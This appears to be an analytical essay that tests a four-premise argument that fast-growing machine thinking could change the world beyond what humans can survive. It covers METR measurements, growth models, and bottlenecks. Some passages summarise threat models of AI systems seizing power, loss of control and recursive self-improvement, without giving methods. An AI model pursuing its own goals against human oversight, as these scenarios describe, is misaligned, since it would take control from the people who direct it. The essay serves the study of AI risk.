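# The argument that growing machine cognition could make the future too strange for humans to survive

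## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, calculating, planning and designing. Researchers have argued for decades about whether it could end the human species. One argument is that as machines do more of the world's thinking, the world will change so fast, and in such unfamiliar ways, that humans can no longer live in it. Most scenarios for human extinction from AI involve machines that seize power or people who use machines as weapons, but this one doesn't require anyone to intend the outcome or the machines to be hostile or disobedient. The main reply is that people have managed rapid change before.

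People who hold the view usually put it in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Non-human processing, meaning thinking work done by machines instead of human brains, grows until it far exceeds human thinking.
2. This growth makes the world change faster and become stranger.
3. People survive only within limits, both on the conditions they live in and on the pace at which those conditions change.
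4. Nothing reliably keeps the change inside those limits.

If all four hold, then sooner or later the change carries the world past one of the limits and humans die out.

Strangeness here means how far a future is from what humans have experienced, can understand or would value. A survivability threshold is the point past which the human species can't continue. A level threshold concerns a condition itself, such as temperature or the food supply, while a rate threshold concerns how fast conditions change compared with how fast people adapt. On a smaller scale, people in a farming region might cope with a new climate that arrives over two centuries, because they have time to breed new crops or move away, but starve if the same climate arrives within ten years.

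An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's similarly broad definition of existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the category into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's direction. Read strictly, the four premises support only a conclusion about extinction, since a survivability threshold concerns whether the species continues. A looser version would cover any existential catastrophe, but its premise 3 would have to address what people need to keep their prospects and influence.

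Even someone who grants every premise can question the inference. Any kind of change could make the future strange, but the limits in premise 3 apply only to particular kinds. A civilisation with baffling art, unrecognisable laws and an economy no human can follow could still have breathable air and plenty of food. So premise 2 has to be about change in the things that human bodies and societies depend on.

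The word "reliably" also leaves the question of time open, since an unreliable safeguard may still last. If the chance of crossing a threshold stays at 1 percent each year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37 percent (0.99^100), and it falls toward zero as the centuries pass. But if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough, because the change slows down or people get better at handling it, the chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero and may be high. Premise 4 therefore has to include the claim that the danger will not shrink fast enough.

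### Takeover, misuse and unpleasant futures

The first argument in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which the research group published in August 2024, is about takeover, meaning AI systems seizing power in pursuit of their own goals. In this argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to get their way. The argument fails without the bad goals. The four premises of the argument about strangeness do not mention goals, so they could hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. If the owners were thousands of competing companies and governments, their combined projects could still remake the food system or the atmosphere faster than anyone can keep track of.

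*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper considers what would follow if AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months. It lists "capabilities growth outpacing society's capacity to steer and adapt" as one danger, and loss of control over AI systems and the erosion of checks on power as two others. This is good support for keeping the topics apart, but weaker support for the idea that change alone would kill people. In the paper, fast progress does harm mostly by bringing forward specific hazards, including engineered viruses, cyberattacks and loss of control itself, and leaving less time to prepare for them.

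Misuse of AI is also a separate matter, because it requires someone who does harm. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) lists it separately in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. In his description, AI that is superhuman at science could invent very destructive weapons, and people might be irrational or malicious enough to use them. But under the same heading, Ngo includes the possibility that people invent a technology that unexpectedly destroys them through bad luck or carelessness. That possibility involves no misuse and fits the four premises well.

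The most similar idea is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. It doesn't require a hostile machine either. But there the harm comes from the loss of influence, which could happen slowly in a world that looks quite ordinary. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) describes two ways AI might lead to extinction, a quick "rogue AI" event and gradual disempowerment. It does not list change that outruns what humans can survive as a separate route.

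Finally, a future can be strange and unwelcome without being deadly. The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, points out that cultures have changed at rates that roughly track economic and technological change. If those rates rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, as Hanson expects, people's descendants will soon hold values that people today would reject, with or without AI. Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most historical changes if they had seen them coming. One reader answered that "all humans die" seems an important extra detail. That detail is important, and premise 3 has to supply it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that showing AI could cause severe disruption falls far short of showing it could cause extinction. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some can adapt even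 after a global disaster. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail.

### Published relatives

No standard text sets out the four premises together. Several authors have published arguments that overlap with them, and Ngo's is the oldest clear one.

After a conference in 2019, Ngo sorted the participants' reasons for worrying about AI into six arguments, ordered roughly from the most specific to the most general. The last, the "argument from large impacts", holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's) will probably affect the world a great deal, even if people are very uncertain how it will arrive, so it is worth finding out how to direct the effect. In the weak version, AGI will transform the economy at least as much as industrialisation did, and so will alter the long-term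 future. Ngo credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the caveat that this argument also requires people to be able to influence the result, which may not have been true of the industrial revolution. In the strong version, AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans gained control of the world through their intelligence, so much more intelligent entities will end up controlling the future unless people find reliable ways to prevent it, and so far they have found none.

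The strong version contains something like premise 4, but it is really an argument about who is in charge. AI Impacts lists it separately as the "second species argument". Ngo came to agree, and a note he later added to the forum copy of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* treats the strong version and three of the other arguments, but not the weak version, as facets of that one. The weak version also has the least bearing on danger, since it concludes only that AGI will matter for a long time.

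AI Impacts has published two versions of its own. The longer one, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), runs in five steps:

1. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments.
2. So it is more likely than they are to change humanity's long-term path.
3. Developments with larger effects on the future are more worth influencing, other things equal.
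4. AI looks possible to influence.
5. So advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

This is advice about where to spend effort. Someone who expected AI to go wonderfully could accept every step.

The version in the 2024 list has just two premises: AI development will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The conclusion has changed from "worth influencing" to "dangerous", and only the second premise supports that change.

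Lovre's undated essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is closer to the four premises, and tries to assume as little as possible about where the danger comes from. Its first premise is that AI will probably bring astoundingly rapid and dramatic change to every aspect of life, more in a short time than "since the dawn of our species". The second is that such change is hard to steer precisely, particularly when it involves very new technology and many powerful parties with conflicting interests. Lovre concludes that the change may turn out "extremely unaligned with human flourishing", but deliberately makes no claim about how likely that is. The essay covers premise 2 and a good part of premise 4 but has nothing corresponding to premise 3, so it concludes only that the change could be bad for human flourishing, not that humans would probably die. That seems right given what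 Lovre assumes, since getting from "hard to steer" to "deadly" requires knowing how much of the space of possible outcomes humans can live in.

A related, more academic argument comes from the study of financial and social crises. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that the main danger of AGI is the loss of what they call the "historical margin of error", rather than adversarial intent. In their account, human societies have always pursued incompatible aims, but slow feedback and sluggish institutions let failures unfold over decades and often kept them local. AGI, they argue, removes this margin by speeding up decisions and tying economies and governments more tightly together. This is a better mechanism for premises 2 and 4 than most. However, the harm they describe is fragile governance and possibly falling welfare across the planet, and they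 do not show that humans would die out.

### An expectation more than a theory

*Request for AI risk quotes*, a forum post seeking quotations for the 2024 list, said the compilers were "struggling to find proponents" of several arguments. These included the pure argument from size and the argument from speed, in which events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. By August 2024 the compilers had one name for each. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the forum edition of the list, cites Ngo (2019) for size and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) for speed. Nathan Young, one of the compilers, estimated an 80 percent chance that each person endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. That estimate seems high for Ngo, who wrote in the 2019 post that he did not necessarily endorse the arguments in it.

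Katja Grace, the list's lead author, does not hold the sheer-change view either. In *Why is the advent of AI a big deal* (2026), she writes that a vast amount of new machine thinking "seems actively great" on its own. She thinks the danger comes from combining it with artificial agents whose values nobody knows.

Yet very similar views come up often in conversation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. Among the pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 11 chains of reasoning relied on technology outpacing human oversight, and 14 relied on a misaligned superintelligence whose goals had no place for humans. The same analysis suggests why the idea can be common but have few written defences. For 76 percent of the conclusions that guests drew about AI, the supporting argument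 had at least one unstated premise, which listeners had to supply themselves. That figure covers optimists too, and every topic from jobs to friendship, so unstated premises are not a particular weakness of this argument.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) heard a similar view when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. A scientist at a leading AI company said of the singularity, the supposed moment when self-improving AI takes off, "I view it as an event horizon", the term for the edge of a black hole, past which no outsider can see. The scientist could not picture the world after that moment. Whether humans could live in such a strange world is a further question, but people who talk this way often go from saying that the future is unimaginable to saying that humans could not survive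 it.

### From "large" to "deadly"

AI Impacts raised several objections to its own two-premise version. "Large" is vague, so it is hard to tell whether the first premise is true in any sense that matters. "AI" covers many technologies, and almost any big enough group of technologies has large impacts. The world would be enormously different if electricity production stopped, yet nobody considers power companies an existential risk for that reason. Small acts can also have large effects, as when a tiny disturbance changes the later course of the weather, so the same reasoning would imply that people should never leave the house.

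The 2021 page also raises a question about the baseline. The impact might be measured against a world that never gets AI or one that stays as it is forever, but neither is likely, and it is unclear why the distance from either should matter. In a June 2024 draft of the list, AI Impacts objected that a neighbouring argument, the one from poorly understood systems, shows that the risk is unusually high but not how high. The same objection applies here, because an impact that raises the risk could do so only from one in a billion to two in a billion.

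These objections succeed against the bare inference from large impacts to large risks. The four premises are meant to replace that inference with something more definite.

Premise 1 avoids the complaint about bundles by referring to one quantity, the amount of thinking that machines do, rather than to everything called AI. People can at least try to measure that quantity. Premise 2 replaces "large" with a speed and a direction, both relative to the world as it is now. The electricity example, as AI Impacts states it, then no longer applies, because continued generation has an impact through people's dependence on it, and a power station that runs as it did last year doesn't move the world in a new direction. The butterfly example no longer applies either, because leaving the house may change which storms arrive next spring without changing the range of weather that people have to live with.

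None of this shows that change is dangerous. Electrification changed daily life a great deal, and people were mostly better off. The argument needs premise 3 to get from change to death, and all the related published arguments above leave that premise out. Its level form is hard to deny, since people cannot survive at every temperature or without food. It is an open question how close AI-driven change will come to those limits. Andrew Critch and David Krueger try to show that the range of safe conditions is small with their Human Fragility Argument, which holds that most possible states of the Earth would kill humans. The rate form is much easier to dispute, because the speed at which people can adapt is not fixed, and AI may help them adapt faster.

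Premise 4 has to supply the missing magnitude, and it is the easiest to assume without noticing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only the feedback that makes things worse, and the criticism applies equally here. Societies notice what is happening to them, people organise and resist, and governments change course. Jedlička therefore finds it sociologically implausible that the world would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Anyone who asserts premise 4 needs to explain why that pushback would fail or come too late. But Jedlička does not present pushback as a safeguard, and argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from how societies react to the expectation of advanced AI, not only from the AI itself. In that case, some of the resistance would add to the change it was meant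 to stop.

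## How much thinking machines now do

Premise 1 is that non-human processing grows until it far exceeds human thinking. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, calls AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor". Cognitive labour is useful thinking of any kind, from walking around a coffee table to planning a corporate takeover. Until recently nearly all of it came from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to increase. A growing population supplies more thinking but also needs more. New concepts and tools help each brain do more, but they still need a human brain to use them. Grace compares the current change to the start of farming, when people began to grow plants on purpose instead of relying on those they happened to find.

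Grace separates four changes that people often treat as one. Two of them are the amount of thinking, which rises enormously as its price falls, and who controls it. Today everyone is born with one brain's worth of thinking, and even people who sell most of it to an employer keep some to follow politics, negotiate and look after their own interests. The head of a large company may direct a million times as much, but what ordinary people keep is still a large part of the world's total. Nothing guarantees them a share of machine thinking, so whoever controls most of it could use it to manipulate everyone else.

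The other two changes concern agents, which are things that have their own goals and act in the world to further them. Grace calls them "guys." Many tools do some thinking without having goals of their own, but companies are turning AI into agents because an agent is worth more to them than a set of tools that a person has to operate. Raising a human agent takes many years, while a company can start new AI agents whenever it likes, so their number could grow very fast. Until now, every new agent that mattered was human and had a lot in common with the people already there, but nobody knows very well what the AI agents value.

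Grace welcomes more machine thinking in itself and sees a risk of extinction only when the four changes come together. This counts against the simplest form of the argument, in which the volume of machine thinking alone is enough to kill people. It doesn't refute the argument, because Grace gives the point one sentence and doesn't discuss how fast a world with so much thinking would change. But anyone who wants to keep the argument separate from takeover needs to explain why the world would still cross a survivability threshold if the new thinking belonged to ordinary people and had no aims of its own. Some of that thinking would go into preventing epidemics and crop failures, and into working out when to slow down.

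### Ways to count it

Computing power is the easiest measure of machine thinking to count. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the computing power used to run AI models grows by a factor of very roughly 2.5 each year. But better software gets more out of the same chips. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount. Counting chips doesn't capture that 500-fold fall in price, or show whether the chips are being used to write advertisements or look for new drugs.

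Another approach is to multiply the number of running copies of a model by the speed at which each one works. The result resembles the size of a workforce, and it accounts for gains in software efficiency. Its weakness is that it treats many mediocre thinkers as a substitute for one very good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the world's side, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted.

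*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task. It is also unrelated to the number of agents running.

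The share of research that AI does would be the most informative measure for this argument, but it is hard to observe, even inside AI companies. Companies can count the code their models write, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a large increase in code output doesn't necessarily speed up research as much, though not all of his colleagues agree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be sped up, even instant coding would only double the pace of research.

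Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of a fixed size. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody can say whether five more points on a test, or one more doubling of a time horizon, is the same amount of improvement each time. Claims about how fast machine thinking grows are therefore always claims about how fast some stand-in for it grows.

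### MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth estimate

The best-known estimate is for what MacAskill and Moorhouse call AI research effort: the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could match what all running AI systems contribute to research. They reason as follows:

1. The computing power in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these multiply "effective" training compute by more than 10 each year.
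2. Developers could use all of that gain to make models of a fixed ability cheaper to run. The same chips would then run about 10 times as many copies each year, which roughly fits the fall in prices since 2022.
3. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year.
4. So the number of copies can grow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.
5. The supply of human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year.

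AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent, while human research effort grows 4 percent. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the headline figure that AI effort grows about 600 times faster. The ratio depends heavily on how growth is expressed. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every 2.6 months and human effort about every 18 years, so in doublings per year the ratio is closer to 80, which is still enormous.

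The calculation assumes that a constant share of computing power goes to research and that research effort grows in proportion to the number of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 times a year is probably too low, because developers can run smarter models instead of more copies. Improvements that developers make after the main training run might triple the figure to 75 times a year.

The comparison may also overstate AI's advantage, because it counts every improvement in the machines' hardware and software but holds human researchers' tools fixed, although people get better computers every year too. But even if better tools doubled every human researcher's output each year, which would be extraordinary, AI effort would still grow more than 20 times faster than human effort.

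A growth rate also doesn't show the starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with AI equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers. If that number grew 25-fold a year, it would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months. But in 2025 they expected AI to reach parity with human research only "within the next two decades", though perhaps much sooner. They also expected the largest training runs to hit limits on electricity and other inputs after growing another 10,000-fold or so. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after parity, which is 100 times the human rate by the same calculation that gave the figure of 600.

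### METR's findings in November 2026

Newer measurements mostly show faster growth than in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

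The doubling time is more trustworthy than the 27-hour estimate. In an earlier version of the test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

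A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans can make it much harder for AI or only slightly harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it has little bearing on recent progress, which has been on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

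Results were worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their weakness here may be a lag rather than a fixed limit.

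Growth would speed up further if AI systems became good at improving AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a feedback loop can easily die out. The Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959, presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next copier a little faster, but the effect went no further. For rapid growth to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort has to keep at least doubling the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the chance of this was about even.

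METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether the loop has started. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

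In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own further development, less than a year away.

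A doubled pace seems to show that AI now contributes a good deal to AI research. It can't yet show that the loop will sustain itself, because a one-off gain from a very good tool would look the same at first. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to expect more than a one-off gain. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, though it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

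### 10,000 agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a person working 2,000 hours a year would put in over 440 years.

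That figure could greatly underestimate or overestimate the human work involved. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. If each agent worked five times as fast as a mathematician, the run would equal 2,200 working years for a mathematician.

But hours that agents work side by side don't add up to one long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because no step depends on the one before. On a problem like Navier–Stokes, many agents probably tried the same ideas or followed dead ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such duplication in human research, conservatively estimating that 100 times as much effort at once speeds research up only about 30-fold. Extending that rule to 10,000 agents gives a speed-up of very roughly 1,000, which reduces the run to 88,000 hours,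 or 44 working years. This is only an illustration, because the rule describes whole fields of research and not a single problem. Still, reasonable adjustments give answers ranging from 44 years to 2,200.

The amount of work done in a human hour also varies. METR's testers are skilled but start each task with little background, and someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. For a problem that nobody had solved, there is no human time to compare with. Mathematicians had probably spent more than 440 working years on Navier–Stokes without settling it, and the agents could build on their published work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agent-hours leave out important human thinking.

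If the same 10,000 agents ran all year, they would log about 88 million hours. Ten million human researchers working 2,000 hours each log 20 billion. The agents would therefore add less than half a percent to the world's research hours, though companies could run many more of them.

### Processing and useful thought

The amount of processing machines do may overstate how much useful thinking they do. Machines can produce large amounts of text that nobody needs, and an agent uses electricity whether or not it succeeds at its task. Garry Kasparov's chess win against thousands of people who voted on their moves also suggests that more thinking does not always produce better results.

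How much the objection matters depends on whether the discount stays constant. If only one unit of machine processing in a hundred is worth anything, and processing grows 25-fold a year, machines would overtake people about 17 months later than if every unit counted. Someone who accepts the growth rate can't reject premise 1 on the grounds that most of the processing is waste, unless the wasted share keeps rising.

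Benchmarks may overstate how much useful thinking machines do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that people extrapolate from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap held steady, internal use would lag the extrapolations by about a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, the benchmarks would seriously overstate how fast useful thinking is growing.

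More processing also can't make up for an ability that models lack. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the measured acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on millions of attempts. A choice of research direction can't be checked so quickly, and METR's failed experiment with AI-designed tests suggests that more attempts don't help much if none of them is good.

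The growth that premise 1 describes is real and very fast, and machines will very likely end up doing far more than people in work with checkable answers. The case is weaker for judgment, though models are improving there too. This difference could matter for the later premises. If machines become much better at producing software, designs and proofs than at deciding which are worth having, people will still have to decide, and the number of human researchers grows by at most a few percent a year.

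## Whether more machine thinking means faster change

Premise 2 begins with the claim that more machine thinking makes the world change faster, but this doesn't happen automatically. The Navier–Stokes agents settled a famous question in 88 hours, and their answer hasn't changed how aeroplanes or water pipes work. Thinking changes the world when somebody turns it into technology that enough people use.

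### An equation for new ideas

Economists often measure a country's level of technology by how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. The standard equation for how that level grows is:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (for example, the number of researchers) and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

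*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers raises technology's growth rate by about 68 percent. But each time the level of technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology's growth settles at 1.25 percent a year (4 × 0.75 ÷ 2.4).

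Suppose AI caused a one-time tenfold increase in research effort, which then went back to growing 4 percent a year. Technology would at first grow about 7 percent a year, but after ten years the rate would fall to about 3 percent because people would already have found the easier ideas. In the long run, technology would be only about twice as advanced as it would have been without the increase. A single jump in thinking therefore speeds up change temporarily, and change stays fast only if research effort keeps growing fast.

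MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that in their conservative scenario, where AI research effort grows fivefold each year for a decade, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level. That much progress would otherwise take more than 300 years.

The scenario extrapolates far beyond the historical data. Human research effort grew about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, or roughly 36-fold, while the scenario has research effort growing about ten-million-fold. An equation that fits the historical data could be badly wrong at that scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an alternative in which ideas don't get harder to find, but growth depends only on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Increasing that number from ten million to a hundred trillion would then merely double the growth rate.

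### When growth explodes and when it fades

Growth can explode when better technology itself supplies more researchers. Software is the clearest case, since a company that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher can run two on the same chips. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, so that A takes the place of S in the equation. There are then three possibilities:

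- If λ is larger than β, each doubling of technology takes less time than the one before. With a difference of 0.5, the first doubling might take 12 months, the second 8.5 and the third 6. An endless series of doublings would fit into about three and a half years, so in reality something outside the equation would have to stop it.
- If λ equals β, every doubling takes the same time.
- If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer. With a difference of 0.5, the times would be 12 months, then 17, then 24. Technology keeps improving, but the explosion fades.

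The ratio λ ÷ β is called the returns to research, and growth explodes if it is above 1. For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values give about 0.3, far below 1. Their scenario of 300 years of progress in a decade depends on AI research effort continuing to grow very fast, mostly through more chips and better AI software.

For AI software alone, the ratio may be close to 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviews the most detailed study of the question and concludes that returns could be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence isn't conclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how to estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Effort is harder to measure because it combines staff, computing power for experiments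 and the computing power that AI assistants use, each weighted by its share of spending.

A small change in the estimated growth of research effort can reverse the answer. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, returns are about 1.2 and growth explodes, but if effort grows fourfold a year, returns are about 0.8 and growth fades. Epoch AI estimates that staff numbers at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but staff are only one of the inputs to research.

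Having more AI researchers also doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers the available chips can run, from capability, which determines what those researchers can do. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the tasks left to humans take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace. Capability gains alone aren't enough for a lasting acceleration either, because efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour, as population growth does for human labour.

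Automation could slow the growth of knowledge. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models researchers who make discoveries by combining existing ideas. As AI takes over more of the work, they combine ideas that are more closely related. At first, more research and AI's help in combining ideas can make up for this, but past a certain level of automation they no longer do, and knowledge grows more slowly. This result comes from a simulation with chosen numbers, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

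Models of explosive growth are older than today's AI. The economist Michael Kremer published one in 1993 that linked population and technology over the past million years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a "law of accelerating returns" in 2001. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites both. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied growth theory to AI in a 2017 working paper. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that explosive growth requires full automation, since rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain growth while other essential tasks lag behind.

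### The slowest tenth of a project

The same objection applies outside research. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with 90 spent on steps that AI can do and 10 on steps that it can't. Even if AI does its steps instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so improving AI's part of the work can't make the project more than ten times faster.

The greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the original time spent on steps that stay slow. Raising the share of instant work from 90 to 99 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times, so most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few slow steps.

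The steps that faster thinking can't shorten are often physical or legal. A trial that checks whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however quickly someone designed the drug. Concrete needs time to harden. A planning authority may have to give residents a fixed period to object to a building. Mathematics has few steps like these, which is one reason AI could move so fast there.

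Some slow steps can be sped up, though. Better analysis can show which experiments are worth running, and laboratories can run many of them at once. Construction is slow partly because there are too few builders, a shortage that robots could ease. Governments can rewrite a rule that holds up a project, and may do so quickly in a war or an epidemic. The figure of ten therefore holds only while people keep doing the project the same way.

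Someone can accept the bottleneck argument and still expect a century of change in a decade. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined a "compressed 21st century" in which AI fits 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, about a tenfold speed-up. Amodei took slow experiments, missing data and legal restrictions into account, and expected AI to find ways around some of them over time.

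### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists call the slow steps "weak links" because they limit the whole process. The standard illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, although most of its other parts worked. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the main sectors of the US economy. They find that machines' productivity at any given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. On this account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and the tasks still done by people hold back overall growth.

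Software, for example, makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so by the arithmetic of weak links, unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. That estimate would be a poor guide to the effect of AI if the new software could also do the work of accountants, engineers and managers, because it would then replace weak links in many other industries.

Growth forecasts vary widely with their assumptions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which AI makes output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. An extra 4 percent by 2040 adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian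 Investor expects at least 30 percent, mainly because of a belief that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent growth, in under 6 at 13 percent and in under 3 at 30 percent.

These people agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks that only people can do now. Past growth is weak evidence about that timing because machines have never come close to doing those tasks.

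### Electricity for the machines

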